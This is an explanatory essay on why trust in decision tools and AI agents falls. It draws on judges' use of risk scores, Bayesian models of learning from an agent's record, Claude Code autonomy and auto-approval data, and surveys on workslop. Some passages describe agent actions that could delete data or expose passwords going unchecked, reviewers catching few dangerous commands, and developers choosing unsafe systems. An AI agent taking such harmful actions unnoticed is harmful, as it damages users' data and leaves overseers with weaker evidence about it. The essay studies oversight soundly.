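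Courts are one of the few places where researchers can compare a tool's recommendations with people's decisions over many years. Several American states give judges a computed risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and keep records of what the judges decide. These tools are much simpler than a modern AI agent, usually a checklist that adds up points, but professionals who were free to ignore them have used them daily.

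### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Kentucky has used some kind of formula in pretrial decisions since the 1970s, though not consistently. In 2011 the state made a risk score a mandatory part of the bail decision. The score indicates how likely a defendant is to miss court or to be arrested again before trial. The new law also required judges to release defendants with low or moderate scores without asking for money, unless they saw a reason to decide otherwise.

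In a brief on reforms in two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if judges had always followed the default, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

A different measure shows a larger effect that also faded. The Intercept, an American news site, reports from a 2018 study by Stevenson that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The two measures differ partly because some of the defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home anyway.

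Judges varied widely around these averages. According to Stevenson and Doleac, some Kentucky judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37%, overruling the default about two times in three. A declining average could mean that most judges partly returned to their old practice, or that a smaller number who had tried the new approach gave it up altogether.

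### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia used a risk score later, after conviction. In the 1990s the state lengthened sentences for violent crime, and to free up prison beds it set out to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. It introduced the score statewide for this purpose in July 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet on the offender's age, sex, record, job and marital status. If the total fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover page recommended an alternative punishment.

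In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were very similar apart from the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows the recommendation's effect. In the first two years, offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

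The researchers then repeated the comparison for each later pair of years. The effect was largest in the first pair, from July 2002 to June 2004, and smaller in the next. In most later periods, they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted from jail or prison also fell, from 45–50% in the earlier years of the 1998–2017 data to 35–40% in the later ones.

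The first of these measures shows a weaker effect, but it doesn't prove that judges had stopped looking at the score, because an effect that can't be distinguished from zero may still be there, hidden by the noise in two years of cases. The diversion rate is easier to interpret as a trend, but it could fall for reasons unconnected with the score, such as a general move towards harsher sentences. Together, the two measures are fair evidence that the tool lost influence, but they don't show why.

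Stevenson and Doleac suggest two reasons why judges came to use the score less. It may have attracted attention in the early years because it was new, and training sessions then reminded judges to use it. Or judges may have tried it and not found it useful, and only this second reason has much to do with trust.

### Whether the judges lost trust

Interpreting a decline in judges' use of the Kentucky scores as a loss of belief assumes that they came to follow the scores because they believed them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Judges had already received the risk predictions before June 2011. In that month, cases with low and moderate scores began to come with a recommendation not to set money bail, while high-risk cases came with no recommendation.

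Albright tested two explanations of how recommendations affect judges' decisions. If a recommendation works only by telling judges how risky someone is, it should have had no effect here, because judges already had that information. If it works by protecting judges from blame, lenient decisions should have become more common in the cases it covered. They did, by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50%. Albright interprets this to mean that a judge who releases someone on the legislature's recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if that person commits a crime.

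Another possible reading is that some judges had the predictions on file but seldom read them until the law required it, since Stevenson and Doleac describe the earlier use of scores in Kentucky as inconsistent. The law would then have changed what judges knew as well as what they risked. On either reading, judges could follow the recommendations more or less often without changing their opinion of the predictions. For example, a judge might follow them less often after discovering, from one widely reported arrest, that the recommendation gave less protection than it had seemed to.

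Judges in Kentucky and Virginia had strong incentives to lock people up, since Kentucky's judges must win elections and Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature. Stevenson and Doleac explain that people commonly believe voters will punish a judge for freeing someone who commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge locks up someone harmless. New Jersey adopted risk scores as part of a wider bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. The governor appoints judges there, and two governors in a row had championed reform. The comparison proves little because so much else differed between the states, but the incentive explanation would predict this result.

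Judges in Virginia told the researchers that they worried about blame, and one result there is hard to explain without that worry. The state had a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. After it was introduced, sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score gave judges who wanted to be lenient something to point to. If so, judges were using the score as a defence, which they could do whether or not they thought it was accurate.

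Judges could also accept a score and disagree with what the state wanted them to do about it. The Marshall Project's *Kentucky’s Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) describes a truck driver charged with distributing child pornography, who said he was innocent and couldn't afford his bail. His score indicated that he was unlikely to flee or be arrested again. Judges may have accepted that prediction, but they refused four times to lower the bail to an amount he could pay, citing the seriousness of the allegations.

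In Virginia, judges disagreed with the score mostly about age. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added nine. Yet offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people seem less to blame for what they do. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) take the pattern of departures from the score as a sign that judges had other objectives.

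Judges faced elections both before and after the reforms, and they were lenient to the young throughout. These constant factors can explain why judges followed the scores so little from the start, but they can't by themselves explain why judges followed them less over time. Something else must have changed, and the most obvious candidate is the push behind the reform. While the law was new and training was frequent, that push may have been enough to outweigh the judges' own preferences. As it weakened, judges would have followed those preferences more. The Intercept notes that nobody in Kentucky oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. In Virginia, a judge who ignored a recommendation for diversion and gave the ordinary guideline sentence was still complying with the guidelines, and so didn't have to justify the decision in writing.

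The rules and tools also changed. Kentucky began replacing its own score with a different one in 2013, partway through the decline. According to The Intercept, the new tool did not change how many people went free. If judges had lost faith only in the old score, a new one might have regained some judges' trust, though they could equally have come to distrust all such scores. Virginia raised its cutoff in July 2004, so slightly riskier people qualified for diversion. Judges may have been less willing to divert them, but the researchers say the change affected very few offenders, so it probably explains little of the fall.

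The speed with which Virginia's tool lost influence also counts against lost trust as the explanation. The tool was meant to predict whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. Its influence was already shrinking in the period that ended in June 2005, before any offender scored under the statewide system had reached the three-year mark. Judges would have seen a few early failures, and perhaps drawn conclusions from them, but they could hardly have known how accurate the tool was.

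The judges also may not have been rejecting something useful. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the Virginia score reduced reoffending. Among offenders who weren't locked up, the tenth with the highest risk scores reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth with the lowest, so the score did distinguish between them to some extent. But it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, and an experienced judge may already have known most of what it contributed. This view needs evidence from a system that improves on human decisions, and nobody has shown that Virginia's judges would have done better by following the score more closely.

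### Ignoring a tool without ever having trusted it

People can leave a tool unused without having lost trust in it, as judges in Pennsylvania did. In July 2020 the state's courts began using a score that indicated when judges should ask for a fuller report on an offender before sentencing. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the commission that built the tool. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the score, and neither could remember it changing what they did.

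Some judges didn't know where on the form the recommendation appeared, and one asked whether it was supposed to arrive in "a winter weather alert". The pandemic had disrupted the training. Years of public criticism had also led the commission to take the risk scores off the form, so judges saw only the words "Additional Information" or "NA". Most judges had settled habits about when to order a report, and none wanted to change them. Several doubted whether such tools were fair or accurate, but they usually raised this later in the interview, as a secondary reason. Judges who were enthusiastic about other risk scores also ignored this one.

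Most of Pennsylvania's judges had never paid the score enough attention to form an opinion of it, though someone who saw only the usage figures might conclude that they distrusted it. Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached took part, but they probably knew more about the tool than their colleagues did, which if anything makes the finding stronger.

The tools in all three states only gave advice, while an AI agent in an office can also act. A judge could abandon the score and decide the old way with no more effort than before, but a clerk who gives up an agent that pays invoices has to start paying them again. This extra work should slow the return to old habits, especially once an organisation has moved the people who used to do it. It could also make a real loss of trust more visible, because staff would be taking on work to avoid the agent. The court evidence applies best to agents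 that only make recommendations, to people with a great deal of discretion and a long-established way of deciding, such as doctors or senior loan officers.

### How to tell lost trust from old habits

Falling use looks the same from outside whatever causes it, but each explanation leads to different predictions. The table lists them for a system whose performance hasn't changed.

| | People have lost trust | Old habits have returned | People fear blame |
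|---|---|---|---|
| Their estimate of the system's accuracy | Falls before use does | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
| When use falls | After mistakes that they have seen or heard about | As training and reminders stop | After a public failure, or as a reappointment approaches |
| Which recommendations they ignore | All kinds | Those that differ from the old routine | Those that could get them into trouble |
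| What brings use back | Evidence that the system works | A reminder, or a default that takes effort to change | Protection for people who follow the recommendation |

Disagreement with the policy appears from the first day and in a recognisable type of case, as with Virginia's young offenders.

The court records allow few of these tests. Nobody seems to have asked the same judges, year after year, how accurate they thought the scores were. A survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite found that only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the score, and one judge explained, "I also don't go to psychics." That judge plainly didn't trust the score, but a single survey can't show whether the judge ever had. The main tools in Kentucky and Virginia also made only lenient recommendations, so we can't check whether judges kept following harsh recommendations while ignoring lenient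 ones, which would have pointed to fear of blame.

Researchers could test this better by comparing judges who differ mainly in luck. Some judges who release low-risk defendants will soon see one of them arrested again, while others with similar cases will go years without that happening. If lost trust explains the decline, the unlucky judges should stop following the score and the lucky ones should continue. If habit explains it, both groups should return to their old ways at about the same rate. A new arrest also brings bad publicity, so researchers would have to check whether the unlucky judges became stricter even in cases without a score. If they did, blame would be the more likely explanation.

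An organisation with an AI agent can find out why use has fallen more easily than a court system can. Every month, it can ask staff how many of the next hundred invoices they expect the agent to get right, and send a random half of them a reminder to use it. Suppose that clerks used the agent for 80% of invoices in spring and 50% in autumn, while their estimate of its accuracy stayed at 90%. They haven't lost trust, so they don't need persuading that the agent is accurate. If the reminder brings use back up, habit was probably the cause. Before sending it to everyone, the office should process some invoices both with and without the agent and compare the results, because the clerks may have gone back to a method that works better.

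## The view that falling trust is often a correction

Trust in an AI agent can fall because people have found out what the agent is really like. Staff who believe a supplier's sales pitch at first will probably think less of the agent after a month of using it. If the pitch was exaggerated, the organisation is better off with their lower opinion. On this view, organisations should care much more about whether trust is accurate than about whether it is rising or falling.

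### O'Neill's argument

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general case, about people and institutions, in a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*. O'Neill rejected the common idea that society needs more trust: "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." O'Neill argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy. Those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. An earlier lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), gives an example of people trusting too little. Some parents wrongly thought the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was riskier than measles, and so put their own and other people's children at risk.

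O'Neill wants people to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. A parent might trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus. Opinion polls don't capture this judgement because they ask about whole professions at once. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures don't show how truthful either group was. Similarly, if 80% of staff say in a survey that they trust the office's agent, that isn't evidence that it gets invoices right.

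Trustworthiness is hard to judge from outside, partly because untrustworthy people have to appear trustworthy. O'Neill wants institutions to give people evidence they can use, and thinks many systems of accountability don't. Patients sign consent forms they can't understand, and may trust the doctor less than if they had heard a short, honest explanation. A clerk who receives a supplier's 40-page safety report on an agent is in a similar position. In O'Neill's example, a shop that takes back socks without asking questions gives good evidence because it makes itself vulnerable to the customer. A supplier that refunded the cost of an agent's wrong payments would make itself vulnerable in the same way.

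This argument is about what to aim for, and it can't show whether a particular fall in trust was justified. Suppose the invoice agent is right 90% of the time and a clerk's trust in it drops from 99% to 85%. The clerk's trust was 9 percentage points too high and is now 5 too low, so it has become more accurate. A fall makes trust more accurate whenever the agent's real accuracy is below the midpoint between the old and new levels of trust, which is 92% here.

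More accurate trust can still lead to a worse decision. If the clerk's trust drops to 84%, it is 6 points too low instead of 9 points too high. But clerks who get 85% of invoices right by hand will then drop an agent that is more accurate than they are. A smaller fall in trust can help a lot if it corrects a bad decision. With 30-second checks and 10-hour mistakes, as in the earlier example, a clerk who thinks an agent errs once in 2,000 payments has no reason to check it. If the clerk learns that it really errs once in 500, they would start checking, and careful checks would be well worth the time.

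### Learning from a record

Someone who learned perfectly from an agent's record could still lose trust sharply after one failure and regain it slowly, though researchers often take this pattern as a sign of bias.

Suppose a clerk knows nothing about an agent and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. An agent with failure rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* runs without a failure. The clerk weights each possible rate by this probability and takes the average:

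∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If *f* of the *n* runs failed, the same method gives (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 100 clean runs, the clerk expects a failure rate of 1/102, or just under 1%. One failure then almost doubles the estimate, to 2/103. The clerk needs another 101 clean runs to get back to 1/102.

| Clean runs so far | Expected failure rate | After one failure | Clean runs needed to recover |
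|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/12 (8.3%) | 2/13 (15.4%) | 11 |
| 100 | 1/102 (0.98%) | 2/103 (1.94%) | 101 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,002 (0.10%) | 2/1,003 (0.20%) | 1,001 |

After 100 clean runs, one failure moves the clerk's estimate of the chance of failure 101 times as far as one more success would, because the clerk already expected a success. Recovery takes longer after a longer clean record, because the earlier estimate rested on more evidence. It is also never complete. By the time the clerk's estimate is back at 1/102, a colleague whose agent had no failures over the same number of runs would be at 1/204.

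To show bias, then, a researcher has to show that people react more strongly than their evidence justifies. That evidence includes everything they know, including what they learned from others. Suppose the clerk's colleagues have run the same agent 10,000 times with 100 failures. If the clerk counts those runs too, one failure after 100 clean runs of their own raises the expected failure rate only from 1.00% to 1.01%. Abandoning the agent over that failure is an overreaction if the clerk can see the office's records, but it may not be if the clerk has only their own runs to go on.

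Under the model, a predictable fall in trust is also a reason for suspicion. After 100 clean runs, the clerk expects the next run to fail with probability 1/102. The new estimate will be 2/103 after a failure or 1/103 after a success, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1/102. A good learner's trust changes with each result, but the learner can't predict whether it will rise or fall on average, because anyone who could foresee having less trust next month should lower it now. If clerks in many offices lose trust in an agent that hasn't changed, either they tend to overreact to mistakes or they started out too trusting.

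An organisation can start out trusting an agent too much even if the supplier has not misled it. Suppose an office tries five agents on 20 invoices each and buys the one with the best score. If all five are really 90% accurate, the best score will average about 97% through luck alone. Managers who expect 97% and get 90% will be disappointed, even though the agent's underlying accuracy has not changed since the trial. Their trust should fall, and they could have avoided the disappointment by testing the winner again on new invoices.

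### How little a clean record proves

The expected failure rate is an average over many possible rates, some of them much higher. An office deciding whether to let an agent work unchecked may care more about how high the rate could plausibly be. It can estimate this with the rule of three. After *n* runs without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate, *p*, is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

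After 300 clean runs, the expected failure rate is 1/302, or 0.33%, but the actual rate could still be about 1%. An agent that fails once in 100 runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, the office would need about 3,000 clean runs. At 20 invoices a day, that takes 150 working days, or around seven months.

A failure makes the test longer. An office that wants to rule out a 1% failure rate needs 299 clean runs, or 473 runs if one fails. An office that withdraws an agent's freedom after its first mistake and restores it months later could therefore be applying one rule consistently, even if the agent's supporters think the office lost its nerve.

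### Where AI agents break the assumptions

These calculations assume that runs are independent, the agent stays the same and the clerk sees every error. All three assumptions are often false for AI agents, which mostly makes a good record weaker evidence of reliability.

Runs aren't independent if the agent handles similar cases in the same way. Suppose 100 clean runs consist of 20 invoices from each of five suppliers, and the agent gets a given supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong. The clerk has in effect seen only five results, so the expected failure rate on a new supplier is 1/7, or 14%. If the agent then failed on an invoice, it would be likely to fail on that supplier's next one too, but the failure would cast less doubt on the suppliers it has already handled correctly than if the runs were independent.

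Agents also change when suppliers replace the model inside them, and a careful clerk would then give less weight to old results. If the clerk discards earlier results every month and processes 50 invoices a month, their estimate of the agent's failure rate can't go below 1/52, or 1.9%, however good the agent is. Frequent updates therefore limit how much trust an agent can earn from its record, though results from before an update usually still provide some evidence. Giving old results less weight also helps trust recover faster after failures, because old mistakes count for less too.

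Hidden errors matter most. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a clerk catches the same share of an agent's mistakes, 300 runs with no visible error would rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and when the clerk does notice a mistake, the agent has probably made about seven in total. Someone who discovers that they have been missing errors should lower their trust by more than the simple formula gives, because the earlier clean runs were weaker evidence of reliability than they seemed.

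An organisation can write this kind of learning into its rules. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats how much authority an organisation gives to AI recommendations as a series of decisions. The organisation can't observe the true state directly, so it acts on its current beliefs and changes how much it delegates as the evidence changes. Under such a policy, reducing an agent's authority would be a normal response to new information.

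### Store managers who delegated more and less

Even people who learn correctly can end up with the wrong level of trust if they stop learning too early. After ten invoices from the 90% accurate agent, a clerk who has seen no mistakes expects a failure rate of 1/12, or 8.3%, while a clerk who has seen one mistake expects 2/12, or 16.7%. If clerks get 15% of invoices wrong by hand and now choose whichever method looks better, roughly two thirds of them give up the agent, even though it is more accurate and they calculated correctly. Ten clerks who pooled their results would typically have about ten mistakes in 100 invoices, so they would expect a failure rate of 10.8% and keep the agent.

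A longitudinal study of 875 store managers, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2025, found a split of this kind. The researchers couldn't directly observe each manager's willingness to delegate tasks to an AI system, so they used a hidden Markov model to track it over time. The model assumes that each manager is in one of a few hidden states, here levels of willingness, and that this state affects how likely the manager is to delegate. Researchers can then use the sequence of decisions to estimate which state each manager was probably in and how likely managers were to move between states.

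The researchers found signs of polarisation. Managers who recognised what the AI could do were very willing to delegate to it and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. They describe a feedback loop in which managers' continuing appraisal of the AI changed their willingness to delegate, and that willingness in turn affected how capable they thought it was. Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better.

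The managers' opinions may have split because the AI suited some stores better than others, for example those with more predictable customers. Managers in the other stores would then have been right to use it less, and the split would show good specificity. If the AI worked equally well in every store, though, accurate learning should have made their opinions more alike, and the split would count against the idea that falling trust is a correction. The difference in performance doesn't settle the matter. Managers may have done better because they delegated, or they may have delegated because the AI worked well in their stores.

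A company could find out by asking a random selection of the reluctant managers to use the AI for a month. If their results improved, their trust had fallen too far, but if the results got worse, the company would have good reason to stop encouraging them to delegate.

### Programmers who approve more and interrupt more

People can also keep using an agent and change how they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at this in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval at all in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. New users, with around ten sessions, stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced ones in about 9%. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

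Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, programmers have learned that most steps are safe but some need attention, which is the kind of discriminating trust O'Neill recommends. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People with accurate trust should intervene less as an agent gets better, as these staff did, although employees of the company that makes the agent are hardly typical users.

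The rise in interruptions may mean less than it seems to. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so interruptions should become more common as people switch to automatic approval, however carefully they watch. If users interrupted 1% of turns in sessions with any manual approval and 21% in fully automatic ones, the increase in automatic sessions from 20% to 40% would raise the average interruption rate from 5% to 9% with no change in either group's rate. A rate of 21% seems high, but a lower one would still explain part of the rise.

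Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, lists the common reasons. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to the report.

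Harder tasks could also explain some of the increase. Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks, which experienced users may attempt more often. Work in Claude Code has also become more ambitious overall. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that the estimated freelance price of the work in an average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

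The same study found that the agent took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. Longer turns give people more chances to interrupt. Someone who interrupts 5% of five-action turns has about a 1% chance of interrupting at each action. The same chance per action would lead them to interrupt nearly 12% of 12-action turns. If experienced users' turns lengthen by as much, a rise from 5% to 9% of turns interrupted would mean that they interrupt slightly less often per action. The comparison is loose because Anthropic rated expertise by how well people seemed to understand the task, not by how long they had used the tool.

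Individual users may also change little while the cautious ones leave. For example, 1,000 new users might include 200 who always approve automatically and 800 who never do. If 500 of the 800 give up the tool and all of the 200 stay, the share approving automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The real effect is surely smaller, but the most experienced users in these figures are an unusual group. They had all signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged more than four a day, including weekends. Struggling beginners may also give up more easily. When sessions ran into trouble, novices left without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else, though they may have kept using the product.

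Independent records suggest that programmers pay attention to what agents produce. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted only 3.5–5.2% of turns but corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts. They still made corrections when they had the agent write all the code.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always check its actions as closely, however. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code doesn't protect against a harmful action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security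 or privacy incidents were less careful about approvals, whereas they should have been more careful if bad news corrected people's trust. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, so this doesn't prove that the news had no effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people supervise agents better as they learn.

The rules users write for automatic approval also suggest that many of them trust agents too broadly. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything written in a general programming language such as Python, which in practice means almost any command. A user with accurate, specific trust would allow the harmless commands and keep the prompts for the rest.

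Accurate trust can therefore explain Anthropic's February figures, but so can harder tasks and the departure of cautious users. The evidence on approvals also suggests that people judge an agent's code better than its actions. Later usage figures won't settle the question on their own, because Anthropic has made its automatic check the default on several plans, and a session without manual approval no longer shows that the user chose to trust the agent. A better test would be to follow the same people from their first session and compare how often they step in when the agent is about to make a mistake with how often they step in when it isn't.

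Some of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had sensible conditions for giving agents more freedom. Reliability alone wasn't enough. In more than half of their responses, they asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that users can undo. Visible actions give people evidence to learn from. Limits and the ability to undo changes reduce the harm from mistakes, so people need less trust.

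### A panel that lost more than half its members

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps distinguish people whose views change from people who leave. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, ran such a panel with Americans from late 2024 to mid-2025. Nico Ehrhardt's conference talk on the panel, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, describes six waves of questions, about two months apart. In each wave, participants rated how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI assistant, how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions.

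Ehrhardt compares each person's answers with that person's own average to test whether people who found the AI creepier than usual trusted it less two months later, and whether they then delegated less. Ehrhardt also tests whether losses affect trust more than equal gains. The published abstract describes these tests but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether trust rose or fell, or whether any fall was justified.

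The panel began with 1,007 people and ended with 434, a loss of 57%. People drop out of surveys for many reasons, but averages become misleading if those who distrust AI drop out more. Suppose half the participants rate their trust at 7 out of 10 and half at 4, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 55% of the trusting half and 31% of the distrustful half stay to the end, the average rises from 5.5 to 5.9. Tracking each person's change in trust removes this false rise, but it can't show what happened to people who left. If someone quits the panel after a bad failure, the survey misses any fall in trust that followed.

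Asking people about their "favourite" assistant can also hide a loss of trust. Someone who loses trust in one assistant may switch to another and report high trust in the new favourite. Their trust fell when it should have, because the first product let them down, but the ratings could look stable unless the researchers account for the switch. The panel also covered everyday assistants that people had chosen for themselves, so it is at best indirect evidence about agents that an employer has chosen.

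### When checking survives

A person who loses trust and starts checking may also protect other users by giving developers a reason to keep their systems safe. Bashir, Song and colleagues studied this in *Trust or Check?* (2026) using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy those who do well. They define trust as checking less often.

Users in the model can adopt an AI system and never check it, refuse to adopt it, or check it every round and stop using it if it is unsafe. They can also adjust to its record. They can check every round until the system has been safe three times in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Or they can stop using it after three unsafe rounds and check it again only occasionally. Developers choose between safe systems, which cost more to build, and unsafe ones, which can bring a penalty.

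In the main simulations, a safe system earns its user 4 points a round. If each check takes away 0.5 points, a user who always checks keeps 3.5 points a round, one who checks less often once the first three of ten rounds have gone well keeps an average of about 3.76, and one who never checks keeps all 4. As long as systems are safe, checking seems wasteful, and users gradually copy those who have stopped.

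A safe developer earns 3.5 points a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from users who never check, but an average of only 0.39 from those who do, because they leave after the first of ten rounds. If everyone starts out willing to use the system, unsafe development becomes more profitable once more than about 89% of users have stopped checking. As long as around 11% keep checking, developers earn more by building safe systems, which also benefits the users who don't check.

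The outcome depends on how many points users lose by checking. When they lose little, vigilant users persist and developers settle on safe systems. When they lose 0.5 points, the simulated population repeats a cycle in which users stop checking, developers cut corners, and users start checking again. When they lose 1 point, a quarter of what a safe system is worth, users stop checking for good, developers turn to unsafe systems, and users eventually abandon those systems. In the 0.5-point case, the periodic loss of trust makes systems safe again, so preventing it would do harm.

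Checking lasts longer if people experiment. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error instead of copying others. When they tried a random strategy 10% of the time, 56% of developers still built safe systems, even though each check deducted 2 points, half the value of a safe system. Developers can also keep building safe systems when nobody checks, if the penalty for unsafe systems is larger than the extra cost of safety.

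The model is about users and developers in general, and it simplifies both. It assumes that users all have the same knowledge and that checking takes each of them the same effort. It also assumes that developers deliberately choose to be safe or unsafe, whereas many of an agent's mistakes are unintended. Unlike the model's users, an organisation can pay someone to check, so checking can continue even if each clerk gains by skipping it. If the organisation drops a supplier whose agent fails those checks, the supplier may improve the agent, which would also benefit customers who hadn't checked it themselves.

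## The view that the main loss is trust between people

Staff can come to trust one another less even when an agent works well and they trust it about as much as it deserves. On this view, this loss of trust is the most serious harm because it outlasts the software. An office can replace a bad agent in a week, but colleagues who have started to doubt each other's work may keep doubting it.

Offices depend on people accepting most of each other's work without checking it. Suppose an agent saves a clerk 30 minutes on a monthly report, but three managers who used to trust the clerk's reports now spend ten minutes each checking them. The office gains nothing, and with five managers it loses 20 minutes a month. This happens even if every report is correct, because the managers check when they are unsure. Schilke and Reimann (2026) write in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that when trust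 is lower, people also share less information, give less weight to each other's guidance and hesitate to work together.

### Judging colleagues by their work

People judge a colleague's skill and effort partly from the finished work, and AI makes this harder. Suppose half of a manager's staff are careful and half are careless. Careful staff write a polished report 90% of the time, and careless staff 30% of the time. If someone the manager doesn't know submits a polished report, the chance that they are careful is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If AI raises the careless staff's rate to 85%, that chance drops to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85), or 51%, barely above the 50% the manager would assume without seeing the report.

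The manager may trust the staff as much as before on average, but can no longer easily tell which of them deserve more trust. Careful staff lose most, because good work now earns them little credit. Norkin and Kirchner, in *Interpersonal Trust Development in GenAI-augmented Organisations*, describe this uncertainty about the quality of work as a possible threat to trust between employees. They also note that remarkably few studies have looked at how AI affects relations between colleagues.

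AI can also shift work from the writer to the reader. "Workslop" is AI output that looks polished but is of little use, so the recipient has to work out what is wrong with it and often redo it. In 2025 BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees about workslop. Forty per cent said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with. If AI saves the writer half an hour per document and each case takes the reader two hours, the organisation loses time once more than one document in four is workslop. Of those surveyed, 42% saw the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy.

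The HR Digest's *Leaders Who Rely on AI “Workslop” Risk Damage to Workplace Trust* describes a survey by Zety, a company that sells CV-writing tools. Over half of the American workers surveyed said their managers or supervisors had given them poor AI-generated material, and 85% said it affected their trust in their leaders.

These surveys probably exaggerate AI's role. Recipients often have to guess whether a colleague used AI, and they are more likely to suspect it when the work is bad, so they may not notice when AI helped produce useful work. Colleagues also wrote useless documents before AI. Both companies also have an interest in the result, since BetterUp sells help with workplace relationships and a striking survey brings Zety publicity. Some employers have nonetheless acted on the problem. In *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, Tangermann (2026) describes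 the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-generated internal messages after receiving a flood of them.

### Supervisors who never saw the work

Workslop may not be the whole problem, since even people who use AI well may be trusted less. In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker tested whether AI use lowers trust even when nobody has seen the work. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first study in detail.

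The researchers asked people to write a social media post promoting a university research platform and to report how many minutes they had spent on it. These workers could choose how to produce the post. Detection software then classified each post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised. The researchers paired the workers with 392 full-time managers, who had supervised people for an average of 10.5 years. The managers knew only how the software had classified the posts, which they never saw, and had to decide whether to rely on the worker's time report or pay to verify it.

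| Manager's choice | If the worker was honest | If the worker exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the report | Manager gets $1.50, worker gets $0.75 | Manager gets nothing, worker gets up to $1.50 |
| Verify the report | Manager gets $1.00 | Manager gets $1.00 |

Managers had a 68% chance of relying on the report if the worker had written the post, 24% if AI had generated it and 11% if the worker had plagiarised it. These figures are the chance that a manager would accept one claim about time from a stranger, though press accounts tend to give the first two as the chance that supervisors trusted an employee.

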